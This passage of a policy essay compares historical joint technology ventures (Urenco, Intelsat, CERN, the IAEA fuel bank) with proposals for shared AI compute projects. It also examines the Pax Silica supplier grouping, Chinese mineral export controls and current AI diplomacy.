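Urenco's technology is closer to advanced AI in that it has serious military uses. The company enriches uranium in centrifuges, which can make either reactor fuel or material for bombs. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to develop the technology together in the Treaty of Almelo, signed in March 1970 and published in the UK Treaty Series as *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971).

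Each country had the right to an equal stake and one vote on a Joint Committee, which had to decide unanimously. The committee had to approve equipment exports, licensing of the technology to other countries and the site of any major plant. None of the three could exploit centrifuges commercially outside the partnership, and none could leave in the first ten years.

The treaty also limited the members' power to refuse each other. Urenco had to do its best to meet every order from customers in the three countries, even if this meant building new capacity. If the company and the other governments would not pay for all the expansion, the customer's country could cover the rest, and Urenco then had to fill the order. I think this clause is the best model for a compute partnership because a member that needed more chips could get them by paying, although another member could still object to the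 site.

Urenco grew even though its three governments had to agree unanimously. They first planned a capacity of 350 tonnes of separative work (the standard measure of enrichment) a year, which the British government told Parliament would be split between Capenhurst in England and Almelo in the Netherlands (Hansard, 1969). By the end of 2012, Urenco had 48 times that capacity and nearly 30% of the world market (Hibbs and Rengifo, 2013, *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?*).

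The security record was much worse. According to Laufer's *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (2005), Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined a Dutch subcontractor in May 1972 and visited the Almelo plant without clearance within a week. In late 1974 his employers assigned him to translate German centrifuge designs and left him alone with them for 16 days. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copied blueprints and contacts at nearly 100 suppliers. Pakistan enriched its first uranium in April 1978, and Khan later sold the technology to Iran and Libya.

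The partners' rules should have prevented this. All three governments had to approve access for anyone from a fourth country, according to *Part 1* (2021), a summary of a British government file on the affair. Nobody on the Dutch side asked the other two. A security officer had to retire for failing to inform the joint body, but by then Khan had seen the designs. In January 1980 an MP asked Margaret Thatcher why the Dutch had waited four years to tell Britain, and Hansard (1980) records that she had made her concern "very clear" to her Dutch counterpart. As in the Toshiba-Kongsberg affair, the other governments could not use their veto because they did not know about the case.

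The partners have since separated the designs from the plants. Hibbs and Rengifo explain that a separate company, owned equally by Urenco and the French firm Areva, came to hold the centrifuge technology, and that the enrichment plants operate as "black boxes" that their own operators cannot see into. A compute partnership could copy this by running encrypted models in members' data centres without letting local staff read the weights. But it would have less room for error than Urenco had, because a thief with a model's weights needs only enough chips to run it, whereas Pakistan needed more than two years to get from blueprints to enriched uranium.

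### CERN and the nuclear fuel bank

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, avoids the problem of secrecy by keeping its work open. Its *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results or make them generally available. Each member state has one vote in the governing council (UK Treaty Series, 1960).

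Contributions are much less equal. For 2026, CERN asks Germany for 20.4% of the members' contributions and Estonia for less than 0.2%. Large contributors have some protection in financial decisions. For example, according to CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026), the finance committee's vote on the annual report in June 2026 needed a majority of states that together paid at least 51% of all contributions, while the council's later vote needed only a simple majority of states.

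Germany provides a fifth of CERN's money but has one vote. It can probably accept this because no majority at CERN can take a weapon or a market away from it, and anyone can read the results. A laboratory for research on AI safety could work on these terms. A project to build the most capable models could not publish everything, so its members would care much more about who could outvote them.

The fuel bank in Kazakhstan, described earlier, lets countries buy fuel if their normal supply fails, which is more limited than a share. The IAEA owns 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium there, and donors gave about $150 million to set the bank up and run it, including $50 million from Warren Buffett. A buyer must have a comprehensive inspection agreement in force and pay the market price in advance, so that the IAEA can replace the fuel. Apparently no country has needed to buy any yet, but the reserve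 could still be discouraging politically motivated cut-offs.

A reserve of computing power would have some advantages over a uranium reserve. The agency running it could rent out the chips until a member needed them, and the member could use them from anywhere, while the IAEA had to negotiate transit through Russia for its fuel. However, the government hosting the chips could disconnect a member within hours. The agency would need a treaty with the host forbidding this, and probably reserves in two or three countries.

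| | Who pays | How members decide | What members get | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat, 1964 | Members, by expected use | Votes equal shares; the US has 61% but needs support on 14 matters | Satellite capacity, profits, inventions | Rocket technology excluded |
| Intelsat, 1973 | Members, by actual use | Votes follow use, up to 40% each | Satellite capacity, profits, inventions | Little change |
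| Urenco | Three countries, with equal stakes | One vote each, unanimity | Enrichment, if necessary by paying for expansion | Designs secret, transfers need joint approval |
| CERN | Members, by national income | One vote each, usually a majority | Use of the laboratory, published results | None, and no military work |
| IAEA fuel bank | Donors | Board sets the criteria, Director General applies them | A chance to buy fuel if supply fails | Not an issue |

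### An allied project under American control

Besides the inspection agency and chip agreement discussed earlier, Belfield describes a partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading AI companies. It would start with a pilot project in which governments would commit to buying the next generation of AI chips before production, build a cluster with them and train one advanced model. If that worked, they would build larger clusters and gradually absorb the remaining private and national projects. Chipmakers might eventually sell their best chips only to the partnership.

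The closest precedent for this is the F-35 fighter jet. Allies paid into the American-led programme at one of three levels, which determined how much technology they received and when they got their aircraft. Belfield considers voting by consensus, by simple majority and by contribution, and expects the United States to reject all three because it could be deadlocked or outvoted. The United States would more likely notify and consult the others, then decide itself. The others could object or withdraw, but would have no formal vote. The clusters would be in the United States, and American security agencies would guard them.

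Belfield argues that consultation would still restrain Washington, because allies would stop paying if they disliked its decisions too much. This is a real check while the project is raising money, but a weak one once the cluster is running, because an ally that leaves cannot take its share of the chips with it. The allies would be more like subscribers than shareholders, with access to the models either over the internet or through a licensed organisation in their own country that held a copy of the weights.

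### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out a more detailed plan, though it calls the details almost certainly wrong. The project would aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would ban the training of frontier models outside the project, and one or more companies would develop the AI under contract.

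The United States would provide 52% of the capital, and the other eight founders would together provide 15%. Other countries and companies could buy 23%, and all countries that agreed not to train frontier models would receive the remaining 10% free. Votes would be proportional to shares, except that companies would not vote. Most decisions would need a simple majority. Releasing a model's weights, deploying it or choosing its values would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

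Of the two tests for major decisions, the second protects the allies much better. If companies bought the whole 23% and the treaty counted only voting shares, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, just over two-thirds, and the first test would not restrain it. The second test requires the agreement of six of the nine founders, so the five English-speaking countries could not pass a major decision without at least one of the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Those four could block one together. I would therefore expect an American negotiator to concentrate on weakening the second test, and the allies to give up almost anything else to keep it.

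Forethought also tries to make the votes enforceable. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States. All founders would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down, and each would hold part of the encrypted weights, which would take six founders to unlock. Without such measures, Washington could lose a vote and seize the data centres on its own soil. But if any founder could use the switches alone, an American president could shut down a Dutch or Japanese data centre as easily as the Dutch or Japanese government could shut down an American one.

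Like the first Intelsat treaty, this one would be temporary, with new terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat's renegotiation reduced American power because the American technological lead had shrunk by then, as everyone had expected. The members of an AGI project could not count on the leading country's advantage shrinking, because if the project succeeded, the country that controlled most of it might need the others even less than before.

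### How much compute a pool could buy

European countries already own supercomputers jointly through EuroHPC, a body that pools money from the EU and more than 30 states. Its largest machine, JUPITER, opened in Jülich, Germany, in September 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia chips roughly comparable to the H100. The EU and German authorities split the cost of around €500 million evenly. Researchers from participating countries compete for the EU's share of computing time.

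JUPITER is small compared with the machines of American companies. xAI's Colossus had more than eight times as many chips six months earlier. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the five largest American owners held an average of roughly two million H100-equivalents each at the end of 2025, over 80 times JUPITER's capacity. In February 2025 the European Commission announced "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Five of them together would have about a quarter as many chips as one of those owners held on average, although newer chips would narrow the gap.

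Supporters of a "CERN for AI" have proposed much more. Belfield reported in 2024 that the Commission was considering €100 billion for European AI research over five to seven years. The yearly spending would be more than ten times the annual contributions to CERN, which are about 1.2 billion Swiss francs in 2026. CERN's members would need four or five years of contributions to pay for the hardware in Colossus.

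Proposals at the United Nations are smaller. In 2024 its High-level Advisory Body on AI recommended a global fund that would collect money and donated compute for countries with too little computing power. In February 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres put the fund's target at $3 billion. At Colossus's cost of about $35,000 per chip, that would buy about 86,000 chips but would not cover electricity, staff or replacements. Poorer countries might also get federated access, in which owners keep their machines and lend time on them. This costs less and can start sooner, but the users have no vote and depend on the donor's goodwill.

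A pool can be useful without matching Google or Microsoft. Eighty thousand chips could run existing models for many hospitals and universities, and adapt them to local languages. But no pool governments have funded so far could train a frontier model. Belfield expects that by 2030 the largest training runs could need tens of millions of H100-equivalents and hundreds of billions of dollars, which only the American-led versions could plausibly raise.

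### Why the United States might join

The United States already has most of the world's AI compute, and its companies paid for it without money from allied governments. Forethought estimates that the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. The eight allied founders' 15% share would cover $150 billion of that. That is a large sum, but private investors can also provide money, and they do not ask for a vote on which models to release.

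Allies also have the machines, memory and foundries that American chips depend on. Washington can usually buy these, so a partnership gives it something new only if supply is short or allies might otherwise withhold them. Forethought suggests that members could promise American projects the first chips off the line and expand production to meet the extra orders. Priority access is a better inducement than money, because even a very rich company cannot buy a lithography machine that ASML has not had time to build. Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later, but this means the project would lack a founding commitment from the country that makes most of the chips.

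The allies could also threaten to build their own project. Belfield imagines one that combines Dutch and East Asian chipmaking, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity from France, Canada and Scandinavia. In the 1960s the Europeans considered a rival satellite system but gave up because they lacked the technology. Today's allies are in a stronger position on AI, but Belfield doubts that Japan and South Korea would defy the United States, which defends them against China.

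Forethought thinks the US government would be more likely to agree if its leaders expected an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, since other countries would then take much greater risks to avoid being left behind. I am less sure, because a government that believed it was about to gain a decisive advantage would have the most to lose by sharing it. Intelsat's history suggests that a leading country shares more readily when it wants other countries as customers and political supporters, and American AI companies do want foreign customers.

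### Whether more members mean more leaks

If each member of a project independently has a 5% chance of a serious leak in a given year, the chance that at least one of them leaks is 14% with three members and 37% with nine. Khan took German designs from a Dutch contractor, so Germany lost them through a partner's mistake.

But a national project can leak too. Belfield notes that Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project included several Americans, although Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the most important, was a British citizen. A joint project would also replace private companies, whose security in 2024 could not reliably stop criminal gangs, let alone foreign intelligence services. Belfield therefore ranks an allied project as less secure than a national one but more secure than a private one. That ranking seems right if one country's security staff guard a single site, but doubtful if nine governments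 each guard their own.

Keeping every chip and every copy of the weights in the United States is the safest arrangement against theft because there are fewer places to steal from, but it leaves the allies with nothing if Washington breaks its promises. Forethought's split encryption is meant to avoid this choice, since a thief or a defecting government would need parts from several countries. Forethought proposes it only "if technically feasible", and engineers have yet to show that it would work for models at this scale. Until they do, members could at least share the chips more widely than the most dangerous models.

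### One project or several

A single project with a monopoly would have no rival to race against, so it could take more time over safety, but fewer outsiders would be able to restrain it. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* points out that other countries might restrain a single leading state by threatening war or withholding chipmaking tools, whereas a consortium of governments could include the entire supply chain and would face fewer potential opponents.

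Forethought replies that democratic governments would insist on checks inside the project because each would fear being shut out. They probably would, as the founders' test illustrates, but those checks protect founders. Brazil's free share would be around 0.16%, and a board seat requires more than 1% of the investment. If Brazil started training its own frontier model, it would lose access to the project's AI and could not trade AI products with the members. A country in that position could find it harder to deal with nine governments that vote fairly among themselves than with one government that has competitors.

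Joint ownership does not require a monopoly. Intelsat's members at first ruled out regional satellite systems, but the 1973 agreement provided a procedure for setting them up, and those systems later gave users a choice. Several medium-sized states could pool 100,000 or 200,000 chips without banning anyone's training runs. They could cap each member's vote, place the machines in at least two countries and adopt Urenco's rule that a member can always buy more capacity if it pays for the expansion. The pool would still need chips from Nvidia and, for some locations, American licences. But its members would have an alternative if a foreign provider cut them off, and they could set it up without US membership.

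## States outside the suppliers' group

Brazil, Kenya and most other countries control no step in the chip supply chain, so whatever the suppliers agree on will affect them as buyers. A supplier club is a group of states that control chokepoints and coordinate everyone else's access to them. CoCom was one, and since December 2025 the United States has been gathering chip-supplying states into a looser grouping called Pax Silica. China is also outside Pax Silica, but it refines most of the minerals that chipmakers need and can withhold them if the suppliers refuse to sell to it.

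### Whether outsiders have a reason to accept a club

Supporters of a club can appeal to Buchanan and Keohane's standard, which gives special weight to the consent of democratic states. The five places that dominate chipmaking (the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea) are all democracies, so a club of these five would meet the standard better than Wassenaar, where Russia has a veto. But each member government answers to its own voters, and Buchanan and Keohane themselves warn that democratic governments neglect foreigners. The members' consent explains why the club may bind them, but not why a Kenyan university should accept the club's refusal to supply it.

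The danger of misuse is a better defence of such controls. If a club kept chips from people who wanted to build a cyberweapon, hospitals in Nairobi would be safer too, and Kenya would have a reason to cooperate even without a vote. That reason applies only to the extent that the controls target the danger. The Dutch licensing framework also aims to preserve Dutch technological leadership, which doesn't benefit the buyers it excludes. Outsiders could tell the two aims apart more easily if suppliers accepted the same limits at home, for example by refusing chips to any insecure data centre, including their own.

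A suppliers' group can also start small and add members, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group did when it grew from seven states to many more, including China. A few governments can agree on rules that a conference of 190 never would. Critics reply that latecomers must accept rules they had no part in writing, and that existing members can keep a rival out indefinitely, as they have done with China's application to the Wassenaar Arrangement. The prospect of joining therefore helps outsiders only if the entry conditions are public and states that meet them are admitted.

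Critics also object that excluded countries bear the burden of the controls but have no say in them. Defenders can answer that suppliers don't owe their customers a vote. This is fair when customers can buy elsewhere, but a country refused by the only suppliers of an essential technology can't. The group could still consult outsiders on its standards and hear from those it refuses, without giving them votes. Defenders who reject even that have to argue that the need for speed or secrecy rules it out, which is plausible for a particular smuggler but not for a whole country.

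A suppliers' group aimed at one rival also faces the charge that it is an alliance rather than a regulator. SIPRI makes a similar distinction between export controls, which traditionally apply to every recipient, and sanctions, which target one state to change its behaviour. An alliance is legitimate in itself. NATO does not need Russia's consent because it claims no authority over Russia, and democratic suppliers may likewise refuse to sell to a rival. But they cannot expect a country outside the group, such as Brazil, to help stop resale as if their refusal were a common rule.

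Defenders reply that a group formed in response to one country can become a general regulator. The Nuclear Suppliers Group formed after India's bomb test and later wrote conditions that any buyer could in principle meet. This defence depends on whether the targeted country would get supplies if it met the conditions. The House draft of the MATCH Act fails this test because it sets no conditions for China to leave its list.

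### What Pax Silica commits its members to

Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025. It had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). India signed in February, and the Netherlands and the EU in June. Taiwan supported the principles in a separate joint statement but did not sign, according to Startmag's *All about Pax Silica*. Four of the five places that dominate chipmaking have therefore signed.

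The signatories committed themselves to very little. In the official text, which Australia published as *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), they "encourage", "support" and "seek" cooperation on everything from minerals to AI models. They will also "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners", covering the full range of AI technology. The text does not define a trusted partner or name anyone to decide who qualifies.

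A second version, in NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*, mentions President Trump's call for American leadership and refers to protecting technology from "countries or entities of concern". Australia's version contains neither. A government that trades heavily with China would find Australia's wording much easier to defend, because the NE Global version makes the grouping look more like an alliance against a rival.

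The declaration sets no decision rule and does not provide for votes, a secretariat, a procedure for admitting or expelling members, or a forum for complaints. In practice Washington invites new members. India was absent from the first signing, and the American ambassador announced its invitation in January (Bhandari 2026, *India Signs the Pax Silica*). Without votes, the other members cannot outvote the United States, and every member remains free to act alone.

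This lack of structure worried France and some other European governments, which asked who would steer the EU's participation and whether Washington might divide the member states, according to Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission*. The European Commission reassured them that the declaration is not legally binding and does not affect EU export controls. It also promised to consult member governments before Pax Silica meetings, which gives France a say in the EU's position but not in the American one. The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica* reports a French accusation of colonisation, and the reply that Europe makes too few advanced chips to act alone and can better shape the rules from inside. Because Pax Silica has no procedure for making rules, membership gives Europe more access to discussions than power over results.

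Pax Silica's members are not all democracies. Washington seems to have chosen them for what they can supply, as the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* explains. Japan and South Korea bring chipmaking, Australia brings minerals, and Qatar and the United Arab Emirates bring energy and state investment funds. Kazakhstan joined in June. Brazil, South Africa and Indonesia all hold competitive elections but are not members. The argument from democratic consent therefore fits a group of the five main chipmaking places better than Pax Silica.

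### What members received

Governments joined the Pax Silica alliance hoping for economic benefits. The Dutch government expected more financing for AI and more high-tech jobs (Government of the Netherlands, *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance*, 2026). Norway's trade minister hoped for better access to advanced supply chains.

The visible benefits so far are modest. Members get "concierge" help to buy American AI products, the Atlantic Council reports, but foreign companies appear ineligible to join the consortia that sell them. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of this Congress had appropriated or the department had spent. The department also offered up to $50 million for a system to verify cargo, starting in Panama, but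 the public listing showed total funding of $0.

India gained more in standing. The AI Diffusion Rule had put it in the middle tier, and 13 months later it signed a declaration as a trusted partner. Bhandari notes that the initiative had no licensing requirements "yet", and advises Washington to assure partners that it won't arbitrarily withdraw technology they adopt.

Singapore's experience in November 2026 suggests why members might want that assurance in writing. On 15 November Singapore, a founding signatory of Pax Silica, was one of ten governments that signed a further declaration in San Francisco. The next day the US Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access to chips, which put Singapore on a short list of countries with stricter licensing.

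The Netherlands had a similar experience. *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that its trade minister, Sjoerdsma, signed Pax Silica on 23 June during a trip made mainly to argue against the MATCH Act. The government hoped that Congress would see it as a reliable partner and accept that the existing restrictions on ASML were enough. The bill advanced in the Senate anyway. The State Department runs Pax Silica, but Congress writes the laws and the Commerce Department issues the licences, so the State Department's goodwill does not bind either of them.

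The European Commission joined the US-led chip alliance Pax Silica on the understanding that a trade agreement of August 2025 already guaranteed the EU advanced chips, and it planned to seek American confirmation that no export restrictions would apply, Agence Europe reports. Under the same agreement, the EU is set to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips, according to Newswav's *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'*. A country with a small market could not strike such a bargain.

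### Alliance, regulator or neither

The San Francisco declaration brings Pax Silica a little closer to being a supplier club. The ten signatories agreed on shared definitions of sensitive technology and proposed five working groups, one of them on technology security. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that the text creates no trade bans or treaty obligations. Germany, the Netherlands and the EU did not sign it, so any common export policy from this group would not include the Netherlands, which makes the lithography machines.

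Pax Silica also fits poorly with the argument that a club protects everyone from dangerous AI. *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who leads the initiative, wants people to appreciate that "there's no ceiling to technology". The 35 governments that endorsed its separate statement on AI committed to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Helberg's case for the initiative is about dependence. When India signed in February 2026, he said "no to weaponized dependency" and to blackmail, The Tribune's *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency* reports. Many excluded states would say the same about American chips.

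Governments that sign Pax Silica may also face opposition at home. In the Philippines, which has signed, tens of thousands of people protested against a planned Pax Silica hub about the size of 3,000 football fields, according to *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026).

### China's chokepoint in minerals

China refines about nine tenths of the world's rare earths, which are metals used in strong magnets, and almost all of the world's gallium, which is used in some chips. Other countries have the ores but lack the refineries, which pollute, make little profit and take years to build. China has increasingly used this position as leverage since 2023.

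| Date | Chinese measure | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium | Dutch and Japanese rules on chipmaking tools |
| December 2024 | Ban on sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | New American chip controls a day earlier |
| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths and magnets made from them | American tariffs |
| October 2025 | Licences for foreign-made goods containing Chinese rare earths | A wider American blacklist of Chinese firms' subsidiaries |
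| January 2026 | Ban on dual-use exports that could strengthen Japan's military | The Japanese prime minister's remarks on Taiwan |

The April 2025 rule was Beijing's response to American tariffs, but it applied to buyers everywhere. Within about two months, some European makers of car parts stopped production lines for lack of magnets, and Suzuki paused production of a small car in Japan. China has since targeted Europe and Japan directly. SIPRI reports that China restricted sales to certain European companies, citing their arms sales to Taiwan, a day after the EU announced sanctions on Chinese firms accused of supplying Russia's arms industry. The *EU Policy Brief* (June 2026) from SEMI Europe, a chip industry association, lists tighter Chinese exports of gallium and germanium among the developments reshaping European supplies.

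According to SIPRI, licensing has also given China a far more detailed picture of which companies rely on its products. Farrell and Newman found that the United States' position gives it the same two powers, to watch others and to cut them off.

This leverage can work quickly, as the Netherlands found in autumn 2025. Its government took control of decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips based in Nijmegen. China blocked exports of Nexperia's chips, and carmakers around the world ran short within weeks, as Gore-Langton recalls. The Dutch government suspended its order in November, after China began letting some shipments through.

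### Bargain or escalation

When two governments have leverage over each other, they can strike a bargain. Suppose the United States values a chip control at 6 units and a Chinese mineral control does it 8 units of harm. The United States gains 2 if both governments drop their controls, and China will agree if the chip control hurts it more than the mineral control helps it. Something like this happened in the autumn of 2025. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, China suspended its October rules for a year, and the United States suspended the extension of its blacklist.

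If American firms find other suppliers and the harm to the United States from the mineral control falls to 4, the same trade would leave Washington 2 worse off, so it would keep the chip control and live with the shortage. A country whose leverage is shrinking therefore has a reason to use it early. The United States and China are both in this position, since American and European officials are paying for new refineries while Chinese firms are building their own chipmaking tools. Leverage shrinks slowly, however. After China interrupted shipments in 2010, Japan took roughly a decade to cut the Chinese share of its rare-earth imports from about 90% to about 60%.

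The same arithmetic shows why other countries fare badly. If Europe also loses 9 from the mineral control, neither Washington nor Beijing counts that loss. They could settle on terms that leave European buyers short of minerals, or fail to reach a deal that would spare Europe far more than either of them would lose by it. Japan and Europe can get their losses counted only by bringing leverage of their own.

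Some commentators want the EU to use its export controls on chip technology as leverage against China. SIPRI advises against this because China has signalled that it would retaliate and because more governments would then treat export controls as weapons. SIPRI concedes that China might continue its coercion even if everyone else stopped, which weakens the advice, since the EU would then give up leverage and might gain nothing. But the EU can hold controls in reserve, and a threat conditional on Chinese behaviour is easier to reconcile with a neutral control list than a standing ban is.

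### China's stated position

Chinese officials appeal to equality between states. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Chinese government opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, and the use of technological monopolies or unilateral coercion to disrupt the AI supply chain. It also called for developing countries to have a greater voice. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai.

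Chinese state media applied the same argument to the San Francisco signatories. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) calls them an "exclusive small circle" and argues that a few countries cannot define AI governance for all of humanity. After the American rule on remote access, China's foreign ministry accused Washington of "long-arm jurisdiction", according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). The State Council, China's cabinet, had already issued regulations in April 2026 that allow countermeasures against foreign laws it considers unlawfully extraterritorial.

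China's own conduct undercuts the complaint. Its October 2025 rules would have required a Chinese licence for a product made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the product's value, far below the usual American threshold of 25%. They would also have required individual review for materials used in advanced chips. China justifies its mineral controls on grounds of national security and non-proliferation. SIPRI reports that other governments find this explanation inadequate, and that China has not publicly acknowledged how far its controls depart from the lists agreed in the international regimes.

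This inconsistency does not make the argument wrong. A Brazilian official can agree with Beijing that a few suppliers should not decide for everyone, and apply the same principle to rare earths.

### What states without chokepoints ask for

At the United Nations, these states have mostly asked for access to compute and a seat in the bodies where governments make the rules. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on building AI capacity, which had more than 140 co-sponsors and called for a non-discriminatory business environment. In the Global Digital Compact that September, all UN members committed to widening access to open AI models, training data and compute. Neither text is binding on the national offices that license exports.

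*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN Secretary-General's advisory body, compared seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries took part in all of them and 118 in none. A few of the excluded states, such as Costa Rica and Panama, have joined Pax Silica, but no state in sub-Saharan Africa had done so by late 2026.

Some excluded states could gain leverage from their minerals. The Atlantic Council warns that Pax Silica's members depend on minerals from countries outside it, and recommends a fund to build refineries where the ore is. Indonesia banned exports of raw nickel ore in 2020 to force companies to refine the metal there, and they did, though Chinese firms built most of the plants. A country that did the same with a mineral that chipmakers need could ask for compute in return for supplying it. Most countries have no such mineral,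 and for them funding matters more. The $3 billion that António Guterres wants for the UN's fund is less than a tenth of what the EU alone is set to spend on American AI chips.

### Where diplomacy stands

The United States and China are talking about AI, but apparently not about who may buy chips. In September 2026 Washington announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account called for AI to remain under human control (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but Voice of America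 found no such agreement in the written statements released afterwards (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

None of these reported commitments covers the supply of compute. The American rule on remote access appeared in the same month, and the Chinese foreign ministry protested that it went against the two countries' common understandings. So far the two governments have dealt with chips and minerals in trade talks, as things to exchange. A serious agreement on human control would eventually cover compute too, because each side would want to know what the other was training and in which data centres.

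Britain hopes to involve more countries through a "Manchester Compact", which Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed on 30 November and Britain will pursue as president of the G20 in 2027. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the UK Prime Minister's Office lists the compact's subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Access to chips is not on the list, although Brazil or India could raise it under beneficial use. Both are G20 members, as are China, Indonesia and South Africa. Kenya is represented only through the African Union, and Taiwan is not represented. The G20 decides by consensus, so the United States could block any promise to supply compute, and China could block any rule on minerals.

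In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to all member states, and a scientific panel of 40 experts who serve as individuals. When it appointed the experts in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. According to Startmag, Helberg has criticised the "digital sovereignty" that the UN's Global Digital Compact promotes and fears it would bring "synchronized mediocrity". The UN track is the only one of the three diplomatic tracks that deals directly with compute, but it treats compute as aid. Governments can use it to ask for money and donated computing time, but not to contest a refused licence. Most refusals come from the United States.
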